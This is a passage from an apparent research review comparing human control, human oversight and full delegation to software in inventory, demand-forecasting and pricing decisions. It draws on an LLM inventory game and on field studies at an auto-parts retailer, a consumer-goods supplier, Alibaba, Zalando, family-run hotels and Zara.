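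The game would also need a time limit. Without one, people in the Control arrangement could take as long as they liked, and the default would again have no effect. Participants could play several products at once or do another task between orders, so that they had to divide their attention. Recording how long they spent on each decision would show whether a better score simply reflected more work.

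Such an experiment would also have to be larger. An 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original gap, or 0.036, requires a standard error of about 0.013 instead of 0.0177. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so the experiment would need 69 × (0.0177/0.0129)², or about 130 people. If each of the three differences contributed a third of the gap, it would need closer to 290. Both figures assume the original experiment's precision per participant and a 5% significance test with no correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment should also use many more than three products, because adding participants would not remove the doubt about other products.

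Even this design would not show whether the steps interact. They might, because a number changes one order while a sentence of guidance can influence many. Stepping in less often may therefore do less harm when people write guidance than when they enter quantities. Adding a fifth arrangement, in which people could override the order only every fourth period, would test this.

### Better software since the experiment

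Baek and colleagues warn that their comparison of Modes B and C depends on the technology and the interface. Stronger models, better ways of turning people's intentions into orders, or more frequent and structured guidance could narrow the gap or reverse it. All the models in their benchmark were small and inexpensive for their time. A stronger model would leave people fewer mistakes to correct in Mode B, and might make better use of their guidance in Mode C. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the classroom experiment, with the same model or a newer one.

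Software scores on the benchmark have risen, however. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.631 on the benchmark's 1,320 problems, compared with 0.538 for the best of the ten earlier methods. The researchers, who work for the Chinese retailer JD.com, used an LLM only before the system went into operation. The LLM drew a seasonal sales curve for each H&M product from the product's description and proposed ordering rules for unpredictable deliveries. The researchers chose among these rules by testing them on separate problems. Once the system was running, statistical forecasts and optimization set every order without the LLM.

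Most of the improvement came from better operations research. The system already scored 0.618 without the LLM's contributions. One change accounts for sales lost while an order is on its way. If 100 customers want a product and the shop has 60 units, its stock falls by 60. The standard target is calculated as if it fell by 100, so it overstates how much stock the shop will need. The new method simulates what the shop can sell.

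Liu and colleagues also calculated that a planner with perfect knowledge of demand and deliveries, but no power to speed up or rescue an order, could score 0.866 overall and about 0.7 with unpredictable deliveries. Keeping a single fixed stock target for each problem scored 0.589, more than any of the earlier methods. A shop couldn't use this approach, because choosing the target required hindsight, but the result suggests that the LLM agent in the classroom, though good for its time, was not a demanding benchmark for people.

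These scores don't transfer to the game, whose three products were not among the 1,320 problems, and no people took part in the new tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had seen some overall benchmark results while developing the system. Still, the benchmark score rose by 0.093, more than the 0.052 that participants in Mode B added to the LLM. Complementarity requires the person and the software together to beat the better of the two alone, so the same players might show none with a stronger system.

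The errors left for an override to correct also change as the software improves. Liu and colleagues let an LLM adjust the finished system's orders in every period on a sample of 124 problems. The adjustments lowered the score by 0.030 for H&M products with a four-week lead time and raised it by 0.010 for H&M products with unpredictable deliveries. The other four effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Here too, adding judgment to a formula helped most when deliveries went missing.

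Even that advantage may not last. According to Liu and colleagues, it is possible to tell from the benchmark's stock accounts within one period whether an order has survived. This is hard to reconcile with Baek and colleagues' description, in which lost units remain in the in-transit total. If Liu and colleagues are right, simple subtraction can find the missing orders in the benchmark, whereas participants in the game had to notice them for themselves.

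Managing one product is a narrow task, though, and people may keep a larger advantage in broader ones. *MerchantBench* simulates running an online shop for 365 days, with supplier events visible promptly and order outcomes arriving later. The best LLM configuration finished with only 27.3% of the net assets that human participants accumulated on average. The study compared people with full automation and did not test mixed teams. But an LLM this far behind would make many more mistakes between pauses than the one in the inventory game, and a person who could write to it only occasionally would have to correct them after the money was spent.

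## Stock and demand-planning decisions inside companies

Participants in the inventory game knew almost nothing that the LLM did not, but buyers and planners in companies often hear things from suppliers, customers and colleagues that never reach the software. Several field studies have measured how well they use this private information. Most compare people's overrides with what the software would have done alone. These comparisons can show whether intervention helps, but not whether people do better controlling decisions or overseeing them.

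### Keeping or dropping car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of car spare parts with stores across the United States. The retailer's software flags products that sell badly so that stores can replace them. It forecasts demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather, the part's history and other data. The company's buyers, or merchants, could override the software and keep a flagged product. They did so more than half the time, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an account of the study from Kushwaha's university, George Mason.

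The experiment tested whether the merchants were right by applying their overrides in some stores, chosen at random, and ignoring them in the others. It ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Where a merchant agreed with the software, both groups of stores did the same thing, so any effect had to come from products on which the merchant and the software disagreed.

Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new to the market, but the software did better for mature and declining products, which were the vast majority.

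To see how the two results fit together, suppose hypothetically that new parts earn 10% of the profit when the software decides alone. If overrides raise profit on new parts by 23%, they add 2.3% to the total. For total profit still to fall by 5.77%, the overrides must cut profit on everything else by about 9%. A retailer that followed overrides only for new parts would then earn 2.3% more than with the software alone.

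Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the difference to information that merchants have and the software lacks. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually goes to a dealer, who buys parts from the original manufacturer. The retailer therefore sells few of these parts at first, and the software has little sales history to learn from. The manufacturer already knows how many the dealers are buying, and the researchers learned from interviews that suppliers and merchants regularly discuss these purchases. For a part that has been on sale for ten years, the software has the sales history and the car registrations, and a merchant's contacts probably add much less. Stock in this business turns over only about once a year, so a merchant who wrongly keeps an old part may tie up shelf space for a long time.

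This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary what the merchants knew. A merchant with no inside knowledge who disliked dropping products could have produced the same pattern. If the software tends to flag new parts too early, a habit of keeping flagged parts would help with new parts and hurt with old ones. A third group of stores that automatically kept every flagged growth-stage product would separate the two explanations. If those stores earned as much as the ones that followed the merchants, the merchants' knowledge of particular parts would have added nothing.

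The merchants' role looks like oversight with a right to override each decision, because the descriptions present the software's choice as the decision and the merchant's as a veto. That is accurate if a flagged part was removed unless someone objected. If it stayed until a merchant confirmed the removal, the merchants had human control, and a busy merchant would have kept weak products by not reviewing them. In either case, the comparison is with the software acting alone.

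### Demand planning with different amounts of intervention

*Human-Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (Ma, 2020), a master's thesis at MIT, comes closer to comparing roles. It studies a large consumer-goods supplier that forecasts how much one of China's biggest online retailers will order. The supplier had introduced a system that combines its own national forecast with the retailer's forecast for the next 13 weeks. The system works in six main steps, from matching product codes to releasing the final forecast for production and distribution.

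Ma compared four arrangements. Some products stayed with the old manual process. Under full delegation, planners started the weekly run and the system did the rest. Under limited intervention, planners could also change two results: the retailer's share of total demand, and the weight given to the retailer's forecast relative to the supplier's own. Under the fourth arrangement, planners could intervene at every step.

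The last two groups also seem to differ in what happened if a planner did nothing. Planners who could intervene at every step had human control, because the forecast went out only after they confirmed it. With limited intervention, the system apparently released the forecast by itself, and planners had oversight with a right to override. But the number of steps also changed, so the thesis's results cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

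| Arrangement | Short-term forecast error | Long-term forecast ÷ actual demand | Retailer's stock (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual process | 1.65 | 3.04 | 1,277 |
| Full delegation | 0.66 | 1.44 | 511 |
| Limited intervention | 0.60 | 1.44 | 381 |
| Intervention at every step | 0.82 | 1.35 | 680 |

The short-term error is the average percentage gap between forecast and demand over two weeks, so 0.66 means 66%. Ma defines the long-term measure as a ratio over 13 weeks, so 1 would be perfect and 1.44 means the forecast was 44% too high.

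All three new arrangements held 47% to 70% less stock than the manual process. However, the planners in the manual group didn't have the retailer's forecasts, so much of the improvement may have come from that information rather than from the software. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about how to divide the work between planners and software.

Among the three groups that used the new system, limited intervention left the retailer with 25% less stock than full delegation, although the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. Intervention at every step left 33% more stock than full delegation and 78% more than limited intervention.

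Planners reduced stock without improving the forecast. They set the weights partly by looking at how much stock was available, so some of their changes were in effect supply decisions. Forecast accuracy would therefore not measure all of what they contributed.

#### How the estimator works

Ma did not simply compare the groups' averages. The thesis uses augmented inverse propensity weighting, a method that estimates the average result if every product had been in the same arrangement. One model predicts each product's chance of being in each group from its price, how fast it sells and how important it is to the retailer. Another predicts the result that the product would have in each arrangement. The method then corrects the predictions with the results that actually occurred:

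estimate for an arrangement = average of [prediction + (*d* / *e*) × (actual result − prediction)]

Here *d* is 1 if the product was in that arrangement and 0 if it wasn't, and *e* is its chance of being there.

In an example with ten similar products, each has a 10% chance of being in the group with intervention at every step. The model predicts an error of 0.80 for all ten. One product ends up in the group, and its actual error is 0.90, so its prediction was 0.10 too low. Dividing that 0.10 by the 10% chance gives a correction of 1.00, so the product counts as 1.80. The other nine count as 0.80 each. The average of the ten is 0.90 because the one product with a known result is used to represent the others too.

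In a large sample, the estimate is right if either model is right, which is the method's main attraction. But both models use the same recorded characteristics, so neither can correct for unrecorded differences.

#### How far to trust the comparison

That would hardly matter if chance alone had decided the assignment, which Ma describes as random. But the groups ranged from 288 to 1,281 records, and the later journal article on the project, *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023), mentions a cap on the number of products with intervention at every step, to limit the planners' workload. The cap would not bias the comparison if chance also decided which products it excluded. If planners or managers had any say, they might have kept intervention for products with difficult promotions ahead, and it would look harmful because those products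 were harder to forecast. Ma acknowledges that the analysis could not rule out this kind of bias.

Another problem is that the same 15 forecasters handled the products in both intervention groups, so checking codes and formats for one product left them less time for others. The figures also need some caution, because a table in either the thesis or the article is probably wrong. Both give the same averages for price and turnover, to two decimal places, though the thesis covers 3,188 records and the article 1,888 products.

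Revilla and colleagues left out the manual group and separated new products, launched within the past six months, from established ones:

| Arrangement | New: short-term error | Established: short-term error | New: long-term ratio | Established: long-term ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| Limited intervention | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 1.35 |
| Intervention at every step | 1.99 | 0.55 | 2.23 | 0.78 |

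For new products, intervention at every step more than doubled the short-term error and produced long-term forecasts that were over twice actual demand. For established products, limited intervention gave the best short-term forecasts, while intervention at every step gave the best long-term ones. Revilla and colleagues overstate this long-term result because they treat a lower figure as a smaller error. If the measure is a ratio of forecast to actual demand, the figure of 0.78 for intervention at every step means the forecast was 22% too low, which is still closer to actual demand than one 59% too high.

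At the car-parts retailer, people improved decisions about new products and worsened those about old ones, nearly the reverse of the pattern at the consumer-goods company. The difference may come from the information the software already had. The retailer's merchants supplied outside news that its software lacked. The consumer-goods system already received its customer's own forecast, so its planners had less to add about a new product and could still misread a few weeks of noisy sales. The decisions also differed. Merchants decided whether to keep a product, while planners had to estimate its demand, and someone can be right that a product will sell without knowing how much. The result for new products also rests on a small group. If the new products were spread evenly, only about 73 had intervention at every step.

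### Small and large adjustments

The consumer-goods study varied how many steps planners could change. Companies can also limit intervention by letting planners change anything but asking them to leave small errors alone. The best-known evidence for this approach is in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which draws on more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse.

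*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, describes how four companies set their forecasts. Three were manufacturers that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. Software produced a forecast for each product, and forecasting, marketing, production and sales staff met to agree the final figure. This gave staff formal control over every forecast, but they used it to different degrees. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer changed only 8% to 14% and kept the software's figure for the rest.

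The comparison is again with the software alone. It needed no control group because the companies had recorded both the software's forecast and the final forecast, and the researchers could score both against the same sales.

They also checked how often an adjustment went in the right direction. Here a small adjustment is one below the median size for its company and direction:

| Adjustment | Right direction, manufacturers | Right direction, retailer |
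|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

Fildes and colleagues suggest that people make large changes when they have reliable information, such as a confirmed promotion, and small ones when they are unsure. Planners may also see patterns in random movements or feel they should improve the figure a little.

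A planner can adjust a forecast in the right direction and still make it less accurate. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units and a planner raises it to 110. The change reduces the error only if sales exceed 105, the halfway point. If weekly sales often vary randomly by 20 units, whether the change helps is close to chance. A planner who expects a promotion to bring sales of 160 and raises the forecast from 100 to 150 will improve it whenever sales exceed 125, so even a poor estimate of the promotion's effect can help.

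When Fildes and colleagues tested a rule that cancelled the smaller half of the adjustments, it did not improve accuracy overall, even though the average results seem to support having overseers step in only when they expect a large error. Stepping in less often would certainly save time, but on data held back for testing, the manufacturers' average error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for products that planners had adjusted upward and from 29.8% to 36.0% for those adjusted downward. At the retailer, the average error barely changed for upward adjustments and rose from 23.6% to 27.0% for downward ones.

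Part of the reason is that changing a forecast by 10 units can add at most 10 units to the error, so preventing small mistakes saves little. The rule also discarded small downward changes, which were usually in the right direction, and kept large upward ones, which did the most damage. Over the whole period, the retailer's upward adjustments raised its average error from 32.1% to 64.9%, while its downward adjustments reduced it from 40.9% to 28.5%.

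An overseer also cannot know in advance which of the software's errors will be large. The size of an adjustment shows only how large the person thinks the error is. Someone who can override every forecast would probably do well to ignore small doubts, act on specific news, and ask for evidence before raising a forecast substantially. Fildes and colleagues found that the four companies did not review why their planners had misjudged the direction of a change, and that the software gave them little help in learning from earlier adjustments.

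Some of the retailer's apparent optimism may have been deliberate. Its staff often confused the forecast with the decision about how much to stock, so they may have built a safety margin into the forecast. Measures of forecast accuracy count that margin as an error.

### Replacing the buyers at Alibaba

The companies in these studies kept people in the process, but Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tried removing them. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways the company ordered stock. Under the traditional method, a buyer could ignore the order an algorithm recommended, which is human control. Under the new method, the algorithm's order was final, so the company fully delegated the decision.

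The contest ran from August 2020 to November 2021 at Tmall Mart, Alibaba's online supermarket, after a trial that began in April 2020 at Freshippo, Alibaba's grocery chain. The first algorithm learned an ordering policy from data such as page views and social media trends. Its successor also modelled how suppliers respond to the size of an order. For example, it might estimate that doubling an order during a lockdown would lengthen the lead time by 30% and reduce the share of the order that arrives by 20%.

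The algorithms held less stock than the buyers and ran out of products less often. For goods with daily sales of $10 million, the first algorithm could add an estimated $19 million a year to profit and its successor $31 million, or about 0.5% and 0.8% of annual sales, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. One of the four researchers works at Chicago Booth, the business school that published the article, and three worked for Alibaba.

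The buyers did worst during lockdowns, when they placed larger orders yet their products sold out more often. When every retailer orders more at once, suppliers fall behind, and the stock that buyers ordered to prevent a shortage arrives late. If buyers respond by ordering still more, they make the queue longer. Orders to suppliers then swing much more widely than sales, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

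By the end of the contest, algorithms were replenishing more than half of Tmall Mart's products, including all the slow sellers. Buyers still handled fast sellers, products with frequent promotions, and contact with suppliers. Each buyer managed 70% fewer products than before.

In Ma's thesis, people helped most with slow sellers. Limited intervention cut short-term forecast error for these products by 44% compared with full delegation, but made no clear difference for fast sellers. The contrast may be due to how much attention people could give each product. A single Tmall buyer had looked after up to thousands of products, many of which hardly ever sold, while the 15 planners in the consumer-goods study had about 1,000 to review between them. Overrides that help when a planner has time to think may be worthless when a buyer has to get through a thousand others the same day.

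The Alibaba contest compared human control with full delegation to algorithms. Nobody had oversight of individual orders, so even a clear win for full delegation wouldn't show how control compares with oversight. A buyer who could stop the algorithm's occasional bad order might have done better than either, or might have replaced good orders with panic buying.

Later work on the same platform suggests that the algorithms also needed limits. Columbia Business School, describing a paper that shares several authors with the earlier work, reports that AI systems for ordering stock often make counterintuitive decisions, need endless tuning, and did not work best with complete freedom. Such limits could prevent some of the orders an overseer would otherwise have to correct, but a company would still have to decide whether people should override the remaining orders.

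### Overrides in store replenishment

Store managers may override automated orders for reasons unrelated to demand. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examines 19,417 combinations of product and store at a supermarket chain, where managers consistently changed the orders that an automated system advised. They may think the advice is poor, or they may have different incentives, since the system is designed to minimize cost. For instance, a manager might prefer deliveries on a quiet day, when staff have time to fill the shelves, and the system may leave out the cost of that work.

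The timing of an order can matter as much as its quantity. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk about a field experiment, describes managers who repeatedly delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. Under human control, managers can delay an order by leaving it for tomorrow, but under oversight they would have to override the system's order.

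There is little recent field evidence on this point. For *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (2025), Li, Wang and Xu worked with a chain that introduced recommendations in some shops but not others. The recommendations raised the reorder point, the stock level at which a shop orders again. The study compares managers with and without advice, so it concerns the quality of human control rather than the choice between control and oversight. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published field experiment in replenishment that varies only the default.

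## Managers and pricing algorithms at Zalando, hotels and Zara

Research on pricing, unlike the research on stock, includes detailed evidence from workplaces with opposite defaults. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm's price takes effect unless a manager changes it, so managers have oversight. Managers have control at nine hotels that buy advice from a software company, because a recommended price takes effect only when a manager adopts it. The clothing chain Zara also gave its managers control, and its records contain evidence of why they often rejected the software's advice.

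| | Zalando | Nine hotels | Zara |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the manager does nothing | The algorithm's price takes effect | The old price stays | Apparently, last week's price stays |
| What the manager can change | Any price, but only downwards | Any price | Any markdown, within company rules |
| How often | Usually once a week | Every day | Usually once a week |
| What the study compares | Oversight with full delegation, by experiment | Control with full delegation, by a model | Managers with and without advice, in a pilot |

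### How Zalando sets a price

Zalando's software forecasts how many units of each product the company will sell in each country at 15 discount levels, from 0% to 70%. An algorithm then picks the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. The company also limits how large a discount can be and how much a price can change in a week, in case a forecast is badly wrong.

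*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how managers can change the algorithm's prices. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. Category managers each follow one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear. They see the algorithm's discount and can propose a deeper one, but they cannot raise a price. Pricing managers in each country then approve or reject the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall discount suits the country's targets. These interventions affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

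A category manager may know that a style is going out of fashion before the sales figures show it. But category managers set the same discount for a product in every country, because they have too many products and markets to set each price separately. If a jacket sells badly in Sweden and well in Italy, a 40% discount clears the Swedish stock but needlessly lowers the margin in Italy. The algorithm can set a different discount in each country.

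### Blocking the managers' discounts

Huelden and colleagues ran two experiments comparing oversight with full delegation. In the treatment groups, Zalando ignored the managers' proposals and kept the algorithm's prices.

The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, it included only the managers' proposals that seemed likely to do badly. For each proposal, the researchers took the predicted profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, ranked the proposals by the difference, and kept the bottom half. They then randomly assigned groups of similar products rather than single products, because a customer who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy a similar pair instead. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not change their proposals in response.

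Ignoring these discounts raised prices by about 36% (the paper's figure of 30% is a difference in logarithms). Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The profit figure is easy to misread, because it uses the absolute size of the profit that the products would otherwise have made:

relative effect = (profit with blocking − profit without blocking) / |profit without blocking|

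A rise of 237% could therefore turn a loss of €100 into a profit of €137, or a profit of €100 into one of €337. The paper does not give the amounts, but it does show that under the managers' discounts, either the better-ranked or the worse-ranked half of these products would have lost money on average. Profit across the whole group was therefore probably close to zero, so even a small change in euros would be a large percentage.

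The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked every intervention, however promising. Across the whole range, profit was 3.6% lower without the managers, but the 95% interval runs from about −9% to +2%. Since most products never received an intervention, the results for those that did are more informative:

| Interventions blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit (95% interval) |
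|---|---|---|---|
| All | −39% | −38% | −12.7% (−29% to +4%) |
| The half with the worse predictions | −27% | −21% | +10.5% (−9% to +30%) |
| The half with the better predictions | −50% | −51% | −32.1% (−54% to −11%) |

The last row shows the clearest profit result. When Zalando blocked the interventions that its tools rated well, it lost about a third of the profit on those products. Managers were making some valuable changes, many of which the tools could identify in advance.

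The evidence on bad interventions is less consistent. Blocking the worse half raised profit by 237% in the first experiment and by 10.5% in the second. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the second experiment had too little data on this group to detect an effect, but even the upper end of its interval is only 30%. Larger discounts in the first experiment may explain part of the gap, since blocking them raised prices by 36%, compared with about 15% in the second. The near-zero profit in the first experiment probably explains more, because it makes any percentage gain look large. The first experiment is therefore good evidence that some managers' discounts reduced profit, but it doesn't reliably show how much profit such discounts usually lose.

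Both experiments were also short. Managers often cut a price to clear excess stock, and a coat that stays at a higher price for two weeks may need a steeper discount later. The paper does not explain how its profit figure treats unsold stock, so the figure may make some of the managers' discounts look worse than they were.

### When an algorithm filters its overseers

Huelden and colleagues recommend using the predicted margin to block managers' weak interventions and allow strong ones. Managers would keep oversight of prices where their proposals passed, and the remaining prices would in effect be fully delegated to the algorithm.

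The prediction can favour a manager's price that the algorithm did not choose. The researchers attribute this to limits on the algorithm, which is not allowed to cut a price too far in one week, although a manager is. When the prediction supports a deep cut and a fashion expert has proposed the same cut, the company has two reasons to go beyond the limit. The manager may then be supplying a second opinion more than new information, and Zalando might get some of the same gain by loosening the limits, but the experiments did not test this.

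The filter is weakest when a manager knows something that the forecast leaves out. Suppose a coat costs Zalando €60, and the forecast is that it will sell 50 at €100 or 55 at €80. The predicted profit is €2,000 at the higher price and €1,100 at the lower one, so a proposal to charge €80 ranks badly. But the manager knows that the colour has gone out of fashion, and the coat will actually sell ten at €100 or 60 at €80, for a profit of €400 or €1,200. The filter blocks a change that would add €800 in profit, because it ranks the proposal using the same mistaken forecast that produced the wrong price.

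Cases like this evidently did not outweigh the bad discounts in the first experiment, but they could in a season when tastes change quickly. Zalando could check by letting through a random sample of low-ranked proposals and comparing the results. This would also preserve some useful data because, as the consultancy CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) notes, overrides change the demand figures that pricing software learns from.

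Zalando's managers can also influence prices without overriding them one at a time. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024), a lecture on the company's methods, describes software that chooses discounts for about 900,000 products across 25 countries. Pricing managers used to enter financial targets, which could conflict with one another and slowed the calculation. In the newer design, they set a single number, alpha, which determines how the software trades immediate revenue against long-term profit. They adjust alpha until the predicted results meet the country's target.

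Choosing alpha is closer to periodic guidance than to an override. It lets managers intervene at a scale of 22.5 million discounts, but they cannot use it to report that one coat is the wrong colour. A poor choice of alpha can also distort far more prices than a poor override. Gouttes argues that a good tool should need as little human interaction as possible, but that some will always be necessary. Pricing managers are responsible for the targets, have to coordinate with marketing and logistics, and may know about a competitor's campaign that is missing from the data.

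### Hotels where the old price stays

In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied nine family-run hotels, eight of them in resorts. Each hotel has about 50 rooms, and the managers spend only a small part of the week on prices. An independent company's software recommends a price for each room and arrival date, using bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices. A manager who logs in sees the recommended price beside the current one. She can accept it with one click, but to set a different price she has to open another screen and type it in. If she doesn't log in, guests still see the old price.

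The data contain 5.9 million daily observations of prices and recommendations and about 60,000 bookings, collected over about 14 months. Recommendations changed about once every seven days, while managers changed a price about once every 35 days. The chance that a manager set a new price on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation had not moved since the last update, and above 11% if it had moved by more than 10%.

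When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation in about two-thirds of cases, and in 84% of cases where the old price had also matched the recommendation. So human control at these hotels mostly meant leaving a price alone or clicking to accept a new one.

When the recommended price rose by 10%, managers who typed their own prices raised theirs by about 7% on average. Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that managers expected the recommendations to be exaggerated.

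### Why an adviser might exaggerate

The software company and the hotel both benefit when the hotel earns more, because the company uses its customers' results to attract new customers. But only the manager has to spend time on each price change, so the company would like her to update prices more often than she finds worthwhile.

Garcia and colleagues build a model around this difference. The ideal price change since the last update has three parts:

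ideal change = *x* + *y* + *z*

The software can detect *x*. The manager learns *y* as soon as she thinks about the price, for instance by remembering that the hotel's chef is on leave. She learns *z* only by thinking harder. When she sees the recommendation, she first decides whether to think about the price. If she does, she either copies the recommended price or puts in the extra effort to set her own. The cost of a wrong price rises with the square of the error, so a 10% error costs 25 times as much as a 2% error.

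Suppose the software's information supports a rise of 10%, but the company recommends 12%. In the model, the manager knows how much the company usually exaggerates, so she correctly reads 12% as 10%. The company still cannot stop exaggerating, because if it recommended 10%, she would read that as about 8% and be less likely to act. A reputation for honesty would not last either, because if the manager believed every recommendation, the company would have a reason to exaggerate the next one slightly.

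The company limits the exaggeration because managers often copy the recommendation. If a manager accepts the 12% increase, the price ends up two points too high. That is still much better than leaving it ten points too low, but exaggerating more makes the copied price worse. The company stops at the point where the gain from more frequent updates no longer covers this loss.

Garcia and colleagues estimate that, across the nine hotels, recommendations exaggerated the price change by a factor of about 1.2. They had no access to the pricing algorithm, so they inferred this from how managers responded. Managers might also have followed only part of a recommendation because they distrusted the software or disliked moving far from the current price. Garcia and colleagues argue that the alternative models they considered do not fit the whole pattern. In particular, managers were more likely to copy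 large changes than small ones, whereas someone who suspects bad advice would normally be warier of extreme recommendations.

### What the hotels lost by waiting

To estimate the cost, Garcia and colleagues calculated how much of the loss from mispricing at a hotel that never changes its prices would be prevented under several arrangements. The existing one, with managers in control, prevented only about 1% to 3% of the loss. Full delegation would have prevented 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. These are shares of the loss, not of the hotel's revenue, and the study does not give the loss in euros.

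About 80% of the gain from delegation comes from changing prices more often. Another 10% comes from removing the exaggeration, which would no longer serve a purpose, and the last 10% comes from sparing managers the effort of processing information.

Delegation does better in the model even though the managers know more than the software. In the estimates for individual hotels, the software's information explains between 4% and 36% of the variation in the ideal price, with an average of 18%. The managers could have discovered the rest, but this took so much effort that they rarely did.

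*On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from Wagner's university, the University of Salzburg, reports that full delegation would increase hotel revenues. This prediction comes from the model, as none of the hotels tried full delegation in the study.

Garcia and colleagues did not estimate what would happen under oversight. Oversight could plausibly beat both arrangements, because prices would change often and the manager could still step in when the chef was away. But she might also replace good prices with bad ones, as some of Zalando's managers did. Some pricing companies already offer a mixture, in which small changes take effect automatically and larger ones wait for a person's approval. Hotels might accept this more readily than full delegation. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) found that people in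 a laboratory delegated more when they could override the algorithm.

### Zara's clearance sales

Managers at Zara also had control, but their usual mistake seems to have been cutting prices too readily. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) covers seven clearance campaigns from winter 2010 to winter 2013, during which Zara's data grew from 56 countries to 84. Each week, the software recommended a price for each category (a set of similar garments that share a price), and a manager for the country confirmed or changed it. Zara left the final decision to managers because it considered "human oversight" important, but under the default-based definition this is human control.

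In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised Zara's clearance revenue by 5.8%. The pilot compared managers who had the software's advice with managers who used Zara's old method, so it does not show what full delegation to the software would have achieved.

Zara expected managers everywhere to follow the price recommendations because their pay rose with revenue. In winter 2010, managers adopted only 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries. Both groups set prices below the recommendation more often than above it. The difference was larger at the franchises, where 38.5% of prices were below the recommendation and 15.1% were above it. Managers often deviated by marking down a category whose price the software recommended keeping.

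Zara's old method helps explain these markdowns. Managers divided the remaining stock by the previous week's sales to see how long it would last, and usually cut the price if it would outlast the sale. Suppose a shop has 600 shirts and sells 100 a week at €20, with four weeks of the sale left. The stock would last six weeks, so managers would usually cut the price. If a price of €12 raised sales to 150 a week, the shop would sell every shirt and take €7,200. At €20 it would sell 400 shirts but take €8,000. The software was designed to maximize revenue, so it would keep the price at €20.

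Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers cared too much about clearing stock because their weekly reports, and later the software's screen, displayed stock and sales prominently. For each extra week the stock would last, the chance of a deviation rose by about one percentage point in both groups.

The number of prices to set also affected the two groups of managers in opposite ways. With each extra price category in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to deviate. They may have returned to the old habit of merging categories to reduce the number of decisions. Franchise managers became 1.5 percentage points less likely to deviate, apparently leaving more of the work to the software, although the evidence for this is weaker. One possible reason for the difference, which the study could not test, is that managers of Zara's own stores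 worked together at headquarters and felt more pressure to prove themselves.

The researchers describe the managers' behaviour as status quo bias, a preference for the familiar. They acknowledge that records of past decisions cannot prove which bias influenced the managers. A manager who marked down slow-selling shirts might have been following habit or have known that customers disliked the colour.

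*How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), an article from Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's school, IESE Business School, reports that managers who deviated more often earned less revenue. This correlation does not show that the deviations caused the lower revenue, because managers with an unpopular collection would have earned less anyway and, with more slow-selling stock, would have been more tempted to deviate.

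### What made managers follow the advice

Zara tried to raise adherence by changing what managers saw. In summer 2011, the software began to display each manager's clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no clear effect. In summer 2012, Zara added the same figure from the same week of the previous year, and adherence among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. A score of 45, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing that it was 50 in the same week a year earlier.

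An important weakness of the comparison is that Zara introduced both changes everywhere at once. Managers of its own stores, who had helped to request the changes, may also have responded to them, in which case the true effect was larger. On the other hand, something else could have changed at the franchises in 2012.

The franchise managers who had followed the advice least increased their adherence by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. Some of this convergence would probably have happened anyway, since people with an unusually low or high figure in one season tend to be closer to average in the next, but that would not explain the rise in the overall average. Average adherence was still below 70% afterwards.

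### What happens when the manager does nothing

When a manager does nothing, an old decision stays in force under human control, whereas the system's errors go through under human oversight. Under control, a hotel manager who is busy for a month keeps charging last month's price, even if a festival has since filled every other hotel in town. As examples of system errors, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall a textbook that automated pricing pushed to $23 million, and another failure that set thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small sellers up to £100,000. Zalando's category managers could not have corrected the second kind of error because they can only lower prices, so the company relies on its automatic limits instead.

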